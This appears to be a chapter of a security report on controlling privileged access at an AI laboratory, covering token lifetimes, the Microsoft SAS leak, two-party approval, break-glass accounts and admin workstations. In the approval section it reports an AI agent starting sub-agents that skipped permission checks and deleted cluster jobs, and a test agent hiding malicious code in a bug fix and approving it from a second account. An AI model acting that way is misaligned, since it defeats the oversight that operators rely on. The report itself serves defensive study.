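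That chance depends on the login at the time of the request. By default, PIM requires extra verification only once per session. Compass Security found that many organisations relied on this default even for their most powerful roles, so a thief who took over a session after that verification might be able to activate a role without verifying again. A stricter setting requires a new login for each activation, but it has a five-minute grace period, which a thief with a very recent session could exploit. For the most powerful roles, Compass Security recommends a phishing-resistant login, a limit of two to four hours and a second person's approval, with restrictions on devices or network addresses as a further barrier.

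PIM attaches the role to the account rather than to the session that requested it, so a thief may not need to make a request. Compass Security showed that a thief with a stolen refresh token, a longer-lived credential that programs exchange for new access tokens, could wait for the real user to activate the role and then exchange the refresh token for an access token with the added powers.

In the invented laboratory, the chance that a given account is privileged at a random moment is 120 ÷ 6,720, or 1.8%. But each engineer makes an average of 1.5 requests a week. If requests come at random, the chance that an engineer makes at least one is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%, in a given week and 95% over two weeks. Account-hours are therefore a fair measure of the risk from an attacker who gets one brief chance, but they greatly understate the risk from one who can stay for two weeks.

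### How long a stolen token works

Suppose a token lasts for a time L, and a thief copies it at a time t that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and L. The time remaining is L − t, and its average is

(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2

A one-hour token therefore works for 30 minutes on average after the theft. One theft in four leaves the thief more than 45 minutes.

This average suits a one-off leak, such as a token that appears on a shared screen. An intruder on the engineer's laptop can take each new token as it arrives and get the full hour every time, so the average understates that risk. It overstates the risk from old copies in logs and chat messages, where expiry helps most because nearly all of them will have expired before anyone finds them. A one-hour lifetime would have disabled the leaked keys that GitGuardian found still working years later.

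A few long-lived tokens can greatly increase the average time a stolen token remains valid. If the laboratory issues ten tokens a day, nine lasting an hour and one lasting 28 hours, the long token accounts for 28 of the 37 token-hours, so a thief who takes a live token at random will usually get that one. The average time remaining is 9/37 × 0.5 + 28/37 × 14, or about 10.7 hours. Replacing the long token with short-lived ones would help far more than shortening the other nine.

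The same formula gives a way to judge Microsoft's 28-hour tokens. If the laboratory disables an account at a random point in a token's life, a one-hour token with no revocation messages works for another 30 minutes on average. A 28-hour token works for another 15 minutes if a revocation message arrives after the longest delay that Microsoft mentioned, and for 14 hours on average if no message arrives. When a fraction p of messages fails, the long token is better only if

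0.25(1 − p) + 14p < 0.5

which means that p must be below about 1.8%. So long tokens are a reasonable choice where almost every server and program handles revocation properly. An AI laboratory with a mixture of research tools should probably not assume that they do.

### What 30 minutes is worth

Half an hour is a short time for someone typing commands and reading the results, but a program sending ten requests a second can make 18,000 in that time. If the stolen token allows the program to create credentials, a single request could give it a new one that still works after the token expires.

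Copying weights takes longer, but a credential may still last long enough for a thief to do it. At 280 megabytes a second, the speed at which the laboratory's training job saves its checkpoints, a thief could copy about 500 gigabytes in 30 minutes, or half of a 1-terabyte model. If the useful part is only a tenth of the file, as RAND advises defenders to assume, copying it would take about six minutes. An interface limited to 100 kilobytes a second would let through only 180 megabytes in 30 minutes, less than 0.02% of the model.

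To keep the average loss to 1% of the model at the higher speed, the laboratory would need tokens that lasted about 72 seconds. Limiting the speed is much more practical. Expiry still helps against attackers who collect credentials in bulk and sort through them later, because a one-hour key will have expired if they first try it several hours after taking it.

### Training runs that last for weeks

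A training run can last much longer than any of these tokens. Suppose the laboratory's next run takes three weeks and saves a checkpoint every hour. If an engineer started it with her own one-hour token, the run could not save checkpoints after the first hour, and she would be tempted to give it a permanent key.

Signed storage links, which are web addresses that include permission to reach a file, have the same problem. AWS limits them to seven days. It also warns that a link signed with temporary credentials stops working when those credentials expire, even if the link has a later expiry date. A run that appears to have a week's access might lose it overnight.

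The laboratory can keep the run going in several ways:

| Method | What the run holds | What a thief inside the run gains | What can interrupt the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | A short token, which it replaces before expiry | The current token, and later ones if the token alone is enough to renew | An outage of the issuing service that outlasts the token |
| Refresh credential | The engineer's refresh token | New tokens with her access until somebody revokes the refresh token or it expires | Her departure, or anything else that cancels her login |
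| Non-human identity | An identity that the platform gives to this job | The job's own permissions while the thief remains inside | A fault in the platform's identity service |

If a program tries each hourly renewal only once, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 504 renewals is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁴, or about 40%. Microsoft's *Create shared access signatures* advises programs to renew storage links well before they expire, to leave time for retries. Retries do not help if the issuing service is down for longer than the time left on the token, so the laboratory should base the margin on the longest outage it expects. It should also require some proof besides the old token for each renewal. Otherwise, anyone who steals one token can keep renewing it, and the L/2 calculation no longer applies.

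A refresh token is more convenient because the run can use it for weeks. Microsoft gives a lifetime of 14 days or more, compared with 60 to 90 minutes for an access token. Compass Security puts the maximum at 90 days unless the organisation sets a shorter limit, and says it can be extended. The run presents the refresh token only to the login server, which can refuse it after an administrator disables the account. But anyone who copies it from the training machines can act as the engineer on every system the token covers. Some services can tie refresh tokens to one device, which helps on a laptop but is awkward for a job that moves between machines.

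Giving the run its own identity is the best of these choices for a run of several weeks. The engineer's grant then covers only starting the job, and can end while the job continues. The job can have permission to write new checkpoints to one folder and nothing else. However, this one run holds access for 504 hours, longer than all of the engineers' grants in four weeks combined (480 account-hours), so the laboratory has to rely on narrow permissions rather than short access.

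### The Microsoft researchers' storage link

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published a link in a public code repository for downloading image-recognition models from Azure storage. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS), a signed string that grants access to whoever has it. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link was meant to share the public models but gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data.

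The private files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. The link also gave full control instead of read-only access, so anyone who had it could delete or overwrite files. The models were in a format that can run code when opened, so an attacker could have replaced them with malicious copies and infected the computers of people who downloaded them.

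The link was originally set to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October somebody changed the date to 6 October 2051. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. By then it had been public for 1,069 days and had another 28 years to run. With the original expiry date, it would have worked for 442 days.

Microsoft (2023) concluded that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. Wiz did not report whether the exposed passwords still worked, and neither company reported that an attacker had used the link. Microsoft's own scanner had found the link earlier, but the system had wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

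Links of this type are hard to manage because the user's browser creates them with the storage account's key and Azure keeps no record of them, so an administrator cannot list them or cancel just one. The usual way to cancel a link is to replace the account key, which also breaks every other link signed with it. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes other Azure links with excessive permissions, which its researchers investigated with Microsoft.

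After the incident, Microsoft recommended a lifetime of one hour or less for every such link. That would not have worked for these researchers, who wanted strangers to download their models for years. Wiz's suggestion of a separate storage account for public files would have suited them better, because even a permanent link would then have exposed nothing private. The original mistake was giving the link too much access, and the 30-year extension gave outsiders more time to discover it.

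### What storage providers recommend now

Microsoft now prefers links that a user signs with a key tied to her own login. According to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, that key lasts at most seven days, and a link fails when its key expires, even if the link's own expiry date is later. The link can never grant more than the signer's own permissions, and she can restrict it to certain network addresses. *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026), a post on Microsoft's storage blog, announced a preview of links that work only for one named user, who must log in to use them, so a stolen link would be useless without that user's login.

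Administrators can also set a maximum lifetime for shared access links across a whole storage account. According to Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*, the default action only logs links that exceed the maximum, and an administrator has to choose the option that blocks them. If a laboratory sets a one-hour maximum but keeps the default action, its 30-year links will still work.

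Amazon's advice is similar. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* compares signed links to bearer tokens and gives a sample rule that rejects any signature more than 10 minutes old. AWS's *Additional guardrails* uses a 15-minute limit, which an organisation can apply to all its accounts. These rules can only shorten how long a link works.

### Waiting, workarounds and habitual renewal

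Most of the evidence on how much these controls slow people down is product rules and anecdotes. In Microsoft's PIM, approvers have 24 hours to answer a request, and customers can't change that period. If nobody answers, the engineer has to submit a new request. A request made on Friday evening could therefore lapse before anyone returns to work, but the rule doesn't show how long people usually wait.

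Engineers are likely to spend more time waiting for approval than filling in the request form. If each of the laboratory's 60 weekly requests takes two minutes to fill in, engineers spend two hours a week on forms. If each answer also takes 30 minutes to arrive, they spend 30 hours a week waiting, though they can do other work in some of that time. Compass Security advises against requiring approval for roles that staff use every day, because it adds little security and wears out the approvers. It suggests granting access to those roles for 10 to 12 hours, long enough for a working day.

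A short limit can also break software. Azure File Sync, which keeps office file servers matched with cloud storage, needs links that last at least three days and stops synchronising if an administrator sets a lower maximum. The laboratory would then have to raise the limit for that storage account or move the synchronised files to another account.

When a time limit is inconvenient, some people replace the expiring credential with something less safe. In AWS re:Post's *Create a presigned URL to upload objects to an Amazon S3 bucket*, a user of Amazon's support forum wanted an upload link that would never expire. One person replied that any link lasting more than 12 hours must be signed with a user's long-term credentials. Another suggested a rule that would let anyone on the internet use that storage location. Both options would solve the user's problem but would be less safe than a link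 that somebody had to renew.

Renewal can become a habit as well. BMT's *Renewing the SAS Token*, an engineering firm's guide for its staff, includes a calendar reminder that appears 72 hours before a link expires. The reminder records why the firm created the link and asks for a review, but renewing is still the easiest response. Microsoft's researchers also had a chance to review their link in October 2021, and one of them, or a colleague, extended it to 2051.

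These cases show how people get round expiry, but not how often. A laboratory could measure this by recording how long people wait after requesting access, how many grants they renew without a break, and how many permanent keys appear after it shortens a limit. If a tenth of its engineers each created a permanent key in response to a new rule, the 4 keys would add 4 × 168 = 672 account-hours a week, more than five times the total for all 60 grants.

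### Access to single records

Time limits do not restrict which records a person can read while access lasts. An engineer given two hours' access to a database of users' conversations to investigate one complaint can usually read every conversation in it. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) proposes granting access to individual records instead.

Bistolfi and colleagues' system starts with a "data contract", which specifies who may see which records, for how long and for what purpose. The software creates an isolated environment, called an enclave, copies only those records into it, and disconnects it from the main database before letting the user in through a gateway. The researchers compare this to a security entrance in which one door must close before the other opens. An attacker who takes over the user's session can reach the records in the enclave but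 has no connection to the main database.

Bistolfi and Georgescu work for AlienGiraffe AI, a company in this field, and Hodson advises it, so all three have a commercial interest in the idea. They support it with accounts of past breaches but give no measurements of speed, cost or security. Some examples fit better than others. In the Snowflake breach, attackers used stolen passwords to copy whole tables from customers' databases, and an enclave could have limited how much data each password exposed. In another case, a company left a database open to the internet with no login. Bistolfi and colleagues count this as a standing permission for everyone, but a company that forgets to add a login could just as easily forget to use enclaves.

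Bistolfi and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot move to other data without a new contract, but, as with eligible accounts, someone who steals an engineer's account may be able to request one. The software that fills the enclaves is also a privileged program, because it needs standing access to every record that any contract might cover.

In an AI laboratory, the idea suits work on a few records at a time, such as reading one user's conversations or checking some suspicious training examples. It would help little with a training run, which has to read the whole dataset, or with model weights, since most work with a model needs all of them at once.

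## Approval by a second person, and emergency access

A thief who controls an eligible engineer's account can request a grant of access as easily as the engineer can. A laboratory may therefore add two-party approval, which requires a second authorised person to consent to a sensitive grant or action. The thief must then also control an approver's account, deceive an approver or recruit one.

### Grants, commands and code changes

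| Needs approval | What the approver sees | What the rule stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grant | A name, a role, a reason and a duration | A thief with one account gaining the role | Anything the role allows once the grant begins |
| A single command | The exact command and its target | One person deleting or copying something alone, by mistake or on purpose | A harmful command that looks routine |
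| A code change | The lines that differ from the current version | One person altering a pipeline or a safeguard through its files | Malicious lines inside a useful change |

An approver who agrees that an engineer may restore a checkpoint does not see the commands she later types. If the restore role can read the whole weight store, anyone using her session can copy all of it under a valid grant. Requiring approval for each command lets the approver check what will run, provided the software stores the exact command the approver saw and runs only that. Otherwise the requester could change the destination after approval. Code review has the same weakness if engineers can add lines after approval, so any later edit should cancel it.

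Approving each command separately interrupts people most often, so it suits a short list of actions. NIST's catalogue has separate dual-authorisation entries for destroying backups, wiping storage media and changing a system's configuration. The general entry, AC-3(2), requires dual authorisation for a list of privileged commands or other actions that each organisation draws up itself. The invented laboratory could list the five actions that define its privileged scope. The system itself has to refuse the command until two authorised people have approved it, so asking a colleague in chat before typing it would not be enough. NIST's wording does not specify whether the requester can be one of the two.

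Few organisations have to adopt this control, AC-3(2). CSF Tools' *AC-3* lists it in none of NIST's baselines, which are starting sets of controls for federal systems.

### How many approvers

Suppose a thief has taken over one engineer's account, and has an independent 0.02 chance of holding each possible approver's account too. With k possible approvers, the chance that the thief controls at least one is

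1 − 0.98ᵏ

This is about 6% for three approvers and 55% for 40. If the laboratory let any engineer approve any other's request, the figure would be close to 55%, and the two-party rule would stop fewer than half of these thieves.

Shortening the list of approvers helps more than requiring another approval. If the laboratory kept 40 approvers but required two of them to agree, the thief would need at least two of their accounts. The chance of that is about 19%, three times the chance when the laboratory requires one approval from a list of three.

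A short list of approvers means longer waits. If each approver has a 20% chance of answering within half an hour at night, there is a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance that at least one of three will. The laboratory could put one approver on call each night, and the thief would then have a 2% chance of holding that person's account on any given night. But a patient thief can wait until someone whose account he holds is on call, which brings the chance back to 1 − 0.98ᵏ, where k is the number of people on the rota.

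Two dishonest colleagues can defeat the rule without stealing anything. If any of the 40 engineers can approve any other's request, 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs could do this. If only three of the 40 can approve requests, the number falls to 114, because each pair must include an approver. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, since an insider then cannot be sure who will review a request. The duty should rotate among only a few people because of the risk from the patient thief.

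### Linked thefts and careless approvals

The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that the two accounts are compromised independently. An attacker who stole one account with a fake login page probably sent the same page to the whole team, and one who controls the login server can sign in as anyone. In the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026, the attacker used one stolen token to get two engineers' tokens, then used those to trigger and approve the release.

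Let c be the chance that whatever exposed the first account also exposed every approver's. The thief's chance of holding an approver's account becomes

c + (1 − c)(1 − 0.98ᵏ)

With c at 5%, this is about 11% for three approvers and 7% for one. Reducing the number of approvers cannot bring it below 5%, so beyond a certain point the laboratory has to reduce c instead. It could, for example, require approvers to touch a hardware key for each approval, so that a stolen session alone would not be enough.

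An honest approver may also accept a false request. If that happens with probability q, the thief succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q) × 0.98ᵏ. With three approvers (k = 3) and q = 30%, this is 34%, against 6% if honest approvers never made a mistake. Careless reading by approvers can therefore add far more risk than stolen approver accounts.

Good measurements of q for access requests are hard to find, but Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* describes a similar task, in which employees review commands before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, runs them. The review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the user's request. Anthropic thought this was probably because almost none of the commands are malicious, so users take little care. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without approval. Approvers of access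 requests also rarely see attacks. At 60 requests a week, one false request a year would be one in 3,120. A laboratory can estimate its own q by sending approvers a few false requests and counting how many they accept.

Some approval rules fail because a person or an AI agent turns them off. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a case in which outdated instructions led an AI agent at Anthropic to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks. One of them deleted many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but no monitoring record exists to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass.

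One actor may also control both accounts. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, with the usual safeguards removed and internet access allowed, an AI agent hid malicious code inside a real bug fix for an open-source project. It then approved the change from a second account it controlled, as ai.rud.is also reports. Unlike a public code site, where anyone can open an account, a laboratory can restrict approval to a list of verified staff. It should keep programs and AI agents off that list, or an engineer could submit a change and have her own agent approve it.

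### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

AccessManager, as OpenAI described it in June 2024, sends each request to approvers according to the resource's policy. Policies can be strict or flexible, and the policy for model weight storage requires more than one approval. When GPT-4 suggests a role, a person checks it at the first request, and again at the multi-party approval step if the policy has one.

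OpenAI did not say how many approvers it requires, so outsiders cannot put a value on k. It also did not say whether renewing an expiring grant needs new approval. If it does not, a holder could make a temporary grant permanent by renewing it. OpenAI also wrote that some research needs exceptions, with other controls to compensate for them.

OpenAI's 2026 job advertisement for the manager of its identity team lists what the company still wants to build, including automatic approval of routine access, a catalogue of resources with their owners and sensitivity, and a graph of who can reach what. Such a graph could help with indirect privilege, because an approver could see what access a role leads to as well as its name. The advertisement also lists making emergency access exceptional as an aim.

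Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended that nobody have persistent access to critical production systems. Employees would instead ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. The paper said that this pattern was already in widespread use at major technology companies and that even new AI laboratories had the resources for it. Anthropic's October 2024 plans combined this approach with mandatory code review for production systems.

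By May 2025, Anthropic was running a system to control employees' access to model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes it as part of ASL-3, the stricter safeguards the company applies to its more dangerous models. To get access, an employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then times out.

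The company also tightened its rules for code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and designated teams own the critical files. Claude helps review routine changes, including small updates to changes that people have already approved. This saves time, but someone could easily hide a malicious line in a small late update, so the shortcut suits less sensitive files best.

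NIST presents dual authorisation as a defence against insiders. Anthropic claims only that it makes the theft of any one account less likely to expose the weights. ASL-3 does not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition covers everyone entitled to request the weights through the two-party system. Before Anthropic widened it on 14 May 2025, the exclusion covered only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Two-party approval probably still deters dishonest employees, but Anthropic does not promise that it will stop them.

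In February 2026 Anthropic extended the description to "other sensitive resources" and redacted a footnote about the control. The August report lists two-party approval among ten controls and, according to ai.rud.is, redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as of October 2026, sets a target of July 2027 for broadly hardening its internal systems. By January 2027 the company also aims to have central records of all critical development work, which AI would search for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. Such a search might find misuse that an approver had let through.

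### Stated practice and audited practice

All these descriptions come from the companies themselves. OpenAI also hired a security consultancy to attack its research environment, and auditors examined Anthropic's early design for ASL-3 and suggested important improvements. Anthropic holds security certifications that required audits, such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. These outside checks are better evidence than a company's word alone, but neither company's account includes a result for two-party approval itself, such as how often somebody read the weights without it.

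A company's own assessment can miss a whole system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's February assessment overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The company later corrected its risk rating for that month from "very low" to "low". METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the same assessment with access to non-public material and found one of its conclusions inadequately supported. That review covered the risks of automated research, so it does not show whether the access controls work.

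An audit of two-party approval could be fairly simple. The auditor would take one month of the weight store's read log, match every read by a person to a request, and check that somebody else had approved the request. Reads that match no request would be exceptions. The number of exceptions matters as much as the rule, because Anthropic acknowledged in its ASL-3 report that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

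### Emergency access

Approval rules can lock out the people who run them, and Microsoft's guidance on emergency accounts describes how this can happen in its own directory. The lockout occurs when every top administrator is eligible for the role but not yet active in it, activation needs approval, and nobody has chosen the approvers. Approval then falls to administrators whose role is already active. There are none, so nobody can approve the first request.

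Emergency access, often called break-glass access, is a sealed route to full privilege for use when the normal route fails. An outage of the login server, or of the phone network that carries login codes, could make it necessary. NIST distinguishes emergency accounts, which an organisation creates during a crisis and removes after a set period, from "accounts of last resort", which stay available and have no automatic end date. Microsoft's emergency accounts are of the second kind. The company recommends these steps:

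1. Create at least two accounts in the cloud directory that do not depend on another login system.
2. Protect them with hardware keys or certificates, and use a different login method from the everyday administrator accounts.
3. Lock the keys in fireproof safes in separate places.
4. Make the administrator role permanently active, and exempt the accounts from login rules that might block them.
5. Alert other administrators whenever anyone signs in to one of the accounts.
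6. After each use, preserve the logs and establish whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse.
7. Test the accounts and the alerts at least every 90 days, and after changes in IT staff.

Shared accounts make it harder to tell who acted. Microsoft therefore also allows a separate emergency account for each administrator, which improves accountability but gives the organisation more accounts to guard.

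Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* adds that organisations should replace the credentials every 90 days and whenever relevant staff change. They should also replace any password used in an emergency, because the computer may have recorded it. A hardware key does not reveal its private key, so the main tasks after using one are to return it to the safe, end the session, and remove any credentials or permissions the user created.

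Regular drills matter because an unused emergency account can break without anyone noticing. Suppose changes elsewhere break the account once every two years on average, and the laboratory repairs it at the next test. The chance that the account is broken at a random moment is about 6% with a test every 90 days and about 21% with a yearly test. A second account helps only if the same change does not break both.

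### The Facebook outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went offline for more than seven hours, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that joins its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected all of it. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented this.

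The failure then spread to the tools for repairing it. Facebook's domain name servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, withdraw from the internet when they cannot reach the data centres. Their withdrawal broke many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages. The out-of-band network, a separate route for administrators, was also down, for reasons not given in Facebook's account. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees lost their email and their door badges stopped working.

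Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down and the equipment was hard to modify even on site. The company had never rehearsed the loss of its backbone, but its drills for losing a service, a data centre or a whole region helped it restart gradually without a damaging surge in power use.

The audit tool was an automated second check, and it failed to catch the mistake. It is impossible to judge whether a human approver would have caught it, because Facebook would not disclose the command or the bug to Communications of the ACM.

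The main lesson for the invented laboratory is to list everything that each emergency route depends on. If the combination to the safe is stored in the vault, the safe will not help when the vault is sealed. If the door to the room uses the staff directory, a directory outage may keep everyone out. Each route also needs a drill with the relevant system switched off, because a test on a normal day would not reveal these dependencies.

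Facebook's engineers concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. The argument is even stronger for protecting model weights, because a theft, unlike an outage, can't be reversed.

### Emergency accounts as standing access

The two emergency accounts are permanently active, which is the kind of privileged access that just-in-time access was supposed to remove. They add 2 × 168 = 336 privileged account-hours a week, almost three times the 120 from all 60 of the laboratory's temporary grants combined. They also need no approval and bypass some of the login rules.

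Account-hours overstate this danger because they count a key in a safe the same as a token on a laptop. An intruder on the network cannot open a safe, and any sign-in to an account that nobody normally uses is suspicious. But the privileged scope should include permission to register a new key for the account, which would bypass the safe, and permission to silence the sign-in alert. Even a working alert arrives only after the sign-in, and a thief copying at the training job's speed could have the useful part of the weights within about six minutes, before most teams could respond.

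The laboratory can keep a second person involved without relying on the approval software by locking the hardware key in one safe and its PIN in another, and giving different people access to each. Someone with access to each safe must then be reachable, so each safe needs more than one authorised person.

Letting one person stop things alone can also reduce how often anyone needs the emergency route. An older version of AC-3(2), preserved in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, did not require dual authorisation when public or environmental safety depended on an immediate response. Under the current version, organisations are only asked to consider the risk in such cases. Revoking a stolen key or halting a suspicious job is urgent and usually reversible, so a single on-call engineer should be able to do either.

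Copying weights out of the store is rarely urgent. If the laboratory keeps the store in a separate cloud account with its own administrators, the general emergency accounts need no permissions there. The weight store's account still needs its own recovery route. The inconvenience of two safes is easiest to justify for this route, because slow access would usually only delay research.

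## Separating administrators' devices, networks and sessions

After a colleague approves an engineer's request, the commands come from the engineer's computer. An intruder who controls that computer can therefore send commands to the cluster even if the request was genuine. Laboratories can reduce this risk by using separate accounts, devices and network routes for administration and ordinary work.

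### From the keyboard to the cluster

Suppose one of the invented laboratory's four cluster administrators has to delete a failed training job. She types the command on a privileged access workstation, a locked-down laptop that she uses only for administration. She reads email and browses the web on a separate laptop.

1. She signs in with a separate account that has no mailbox. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency responsible for Australia's cyber security, recommends three accounts for each administrator: one for ordinary work, one without privileges for connecting to the gateway, and a privileged one for the task itself.
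2. The workstation has no email or web access and restricts USB drives. Its firewall lets it reach only the session gateway and an internal server for updates.
3. She touches her hardware key. The workstation also identifies itself with a certificate whose private key stays in a chip, so someone who steals her hardware key cannot use it from another computer.
4. The session gateway, a server through which all administrative sessions must pass, checks both proofs and starts recording. Other names for it are jump box, jump host and bastion.
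5. The gateway forwards the command over a management network. The cluster's API server has no public address, so computers on the internet cannot open a connection to it.
6. The API server makes its own checks and deletes the job. The cluster's machines can connect only to a short list of outside addresses, so an intruder who got this far would still need a way to send the weights out.

The firewalls between these machines deny traffic by default. Adapted to the laboratory, the Australian agency's rules for management traffic look like this:

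| From | To | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | Workstation, gateway or cluster | Block | Nobody should administer anything from it |
| Workstation | Gateway | Allow | This is the normal route |
| Workstation | Cluster | Block | A direct connection would leave no recording |
| Gateway | Cluster | Allow | Only the gateway may administer the cluster |

Kubernetes complicates this arrangement because researchers submit jobs to the same API server that administrators use, so a firewall cannot distinguish the two groups' requests. The laboratory could give researchers a separate submission service that can only create and monitor jobs. The API server would then accept connections from people only through that service or the gateway.

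Being on the management network should not count as proof of identity. Google recommends "zero trust networking", in which a user's location on the company network grants no privileged access. Ray long relied on network location instead, so anyone who got inside the network could run code on the cluster.

### The clean-source principle

These barriers can all fail if something less secure controls one of them. Shamir (2024) explains in *The Security Principle Every Attacker Needs to Follow* how the clean-source principle avoids this. Whatever a system relies on for its security must be at least as trustworthy as the system itself.

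An attacker who controls an administrator's device can also control the systems the administrator manages from it, as in the graph of indirect privilege. Suppose an attacker would need 90 days to break into the laboratory's cluster directly, 60 days to break into the gateway, and 2 days to take over an ordinary laptop. If administrators connect from ordinary laptops, the attacker can reach the cluster in 2 days. Another year of strengthening the gateway would not change that, but replacing the laptops with workstations that take 40 days to break into would raise the figure to 40 days. The times add together only where an attacker needs to control several things at once, such as a password and a hardware key.

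The clean-source principle helps identify the dangerous arrows in that graph, which run from a less trustworthy point to a more trustworthy one. For example, an arrow from an ordinary laptop to a well-guarded administrator account is a fault, even though the arrow from that account to the cluster is intended.

Shamir calls gateways a relic and considers them inadequate unless the session starts on a privileged access workstation. The Australian agency still recommends gateways, but together with such workstations, so the two positions are closer than they seem. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Privileged User Access Security Standard* (2026) divides privileged work into four tiers and requires these workstations by default for the top two. For the lower two it requires only a gateway, or no gateway for web consoles that staff open from the department's managed devices.

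The department's standard covers permission to change training data or model weights, but its examples come from general computing. Its lowest tier includes triggering a preset action that deploys new code to a live service. At an AI laboratory, such an action could replace a model or remove a filter, so it would belong in a higher tier.

Some systems that can control an administrator's device are easy to overlook. Shamir points out that whoever runs a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can control all of them. Security software that watches a computer for intruders can usually control it too. If the same system manages ordinary laptops and privileged workstations, an intruder who takes it over can install programs on both.

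The cloud company also controls the infrastructure. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) argues that model weights must be out of reach of unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, and of anyone who steals their credentials. It proposes encrypting the weights for particular processors and keeping them encrypted until they are on those processors, so that anyone who copied the storage would get unreadable files. At the time, OpenAI described this technology as nascent and expected it to have flaws.

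Organisations constantly violate the clean-source principle, according to SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025). SpecterOps, where Shamir works, sells training and software for finding such violations, so it has an interest in their being common. But the principle is expensive to follow. In the invented laboratory, all 40 engineers can request cluster-admin for two hours, so under the principle each needs a second, locked-down computer. Making fewer engineers eligible for the role would reduce both equipment costs and risk.

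### Stolen browser sessions

Strong login protects the moment of login, and a thief can simply wait until afterwards. Suppose the administrator uses a single laptop for everything and opens a malicious attachment one afternoon:

1. The attachment runs a program with the same permissions as her other programs.
2. The program copies the session secrets from her browser, including the one for the cloud console, where she signed in that morning with her hardware key.
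3. The thief loads that secret into a browser on another computer.
4. The console accepts it, because the secret shows that somebody has already completed the login.

Once an administrator has signed in to the console, she does not need her hardware key again until the session ends or she tries something that requires a fresh login. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers on a compromised workstation can sometimes steal single sign-on and multi-factor tokens. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* adds that malware can record keystrokes, and that the danger is greatest when somebody uses one device for both daily and highly privileged tasks.

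Newer browsers can tie a session to one device. With device-bound session credentials, the browser creates a private key, ideally in a security chip, and the website issues session secrets that last only a few minutes. To get a new secret, the browser must sign a message with the private key. Report URI, a company that monitors website security, announced in its *Newsletter* (2026) that it was gradually introducing this feature for all customer accounts. Device binding helps stop a thief from using a stolen session on another machine, but malware that stays on the laptop can still send commands through the administrator's browser. A separate workstation for administration avoids the attachments and web pages that would have brought the malware in.

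A virtual machine is a cheaper way to separate the two kinds of work, but its security depends on which kind runs inside it. The Australian agency prefers that both desktops run on a remote server. Its second choice is a physical workstation for administration with a virtual desktop for email. The least secure of its three options is the reverse, an ordinary laptop with a virtual desktop for administration, because malware on the laptop can record everything the administrator types into the window. This option also violates the clean-source principle, since the laptop controls the virtual desktop.

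The ban on web access is awkward for laboratories that rent their machines, because the cloud console is a website. The Australian agency allows an exception for a gateway used only for cloud administration, which can reach only the internet addresses it needs. The laboratory can also configure its cloud account to block administrators who connect from outside its own addresses. Otherwise, a thief with a stolen session could bypass the gateway.

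### Recording what administrators do

Because every administrative session passes through the gateway, it can record who connected, from which device, to which system and for how long. It can also save each command and reply in a command-line session, a video of the screen in a remote desktop session, and each request in a web console session. The Australian agency also recommends logging failed logins, the programs that run on the gateway and the connections it makes to other machines.

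A complete recording of a session may still not show what a command did. If an administrator runs a script called "cleanup", the gateway records only that word, but the script may delete a thousand files or copy the weights. The laboratory therefore also needs logs from the cluster and the weight store, with synchronised clocks so that investigators can put the entries in order. Recordings can also contain passwords and private data shown on the screen, so the laboratory needs to restrict separately who can watch them.

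Administrators must not be able to edit the record of their own actions. The gateway can send each entry within seconds to a store in a separate account with different administrators. The store accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. An intruder who takes over the gateway can stop or falsify later entries but cannot remove those already stored.

A hash chain makes tampering visible even to people who do not trust the store's administrators. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different fingerprint. The store computes

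hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

for each entry, so each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. If somebody alters entry 500, every fingerprint from the 500th onwards changes. A dishonest administrator could recompute them all, so the laboratory has to send the latest fingerprint somewhere else at regular intervals, such as to an outside auditor. The chain cannot protect an action that never reached the log.

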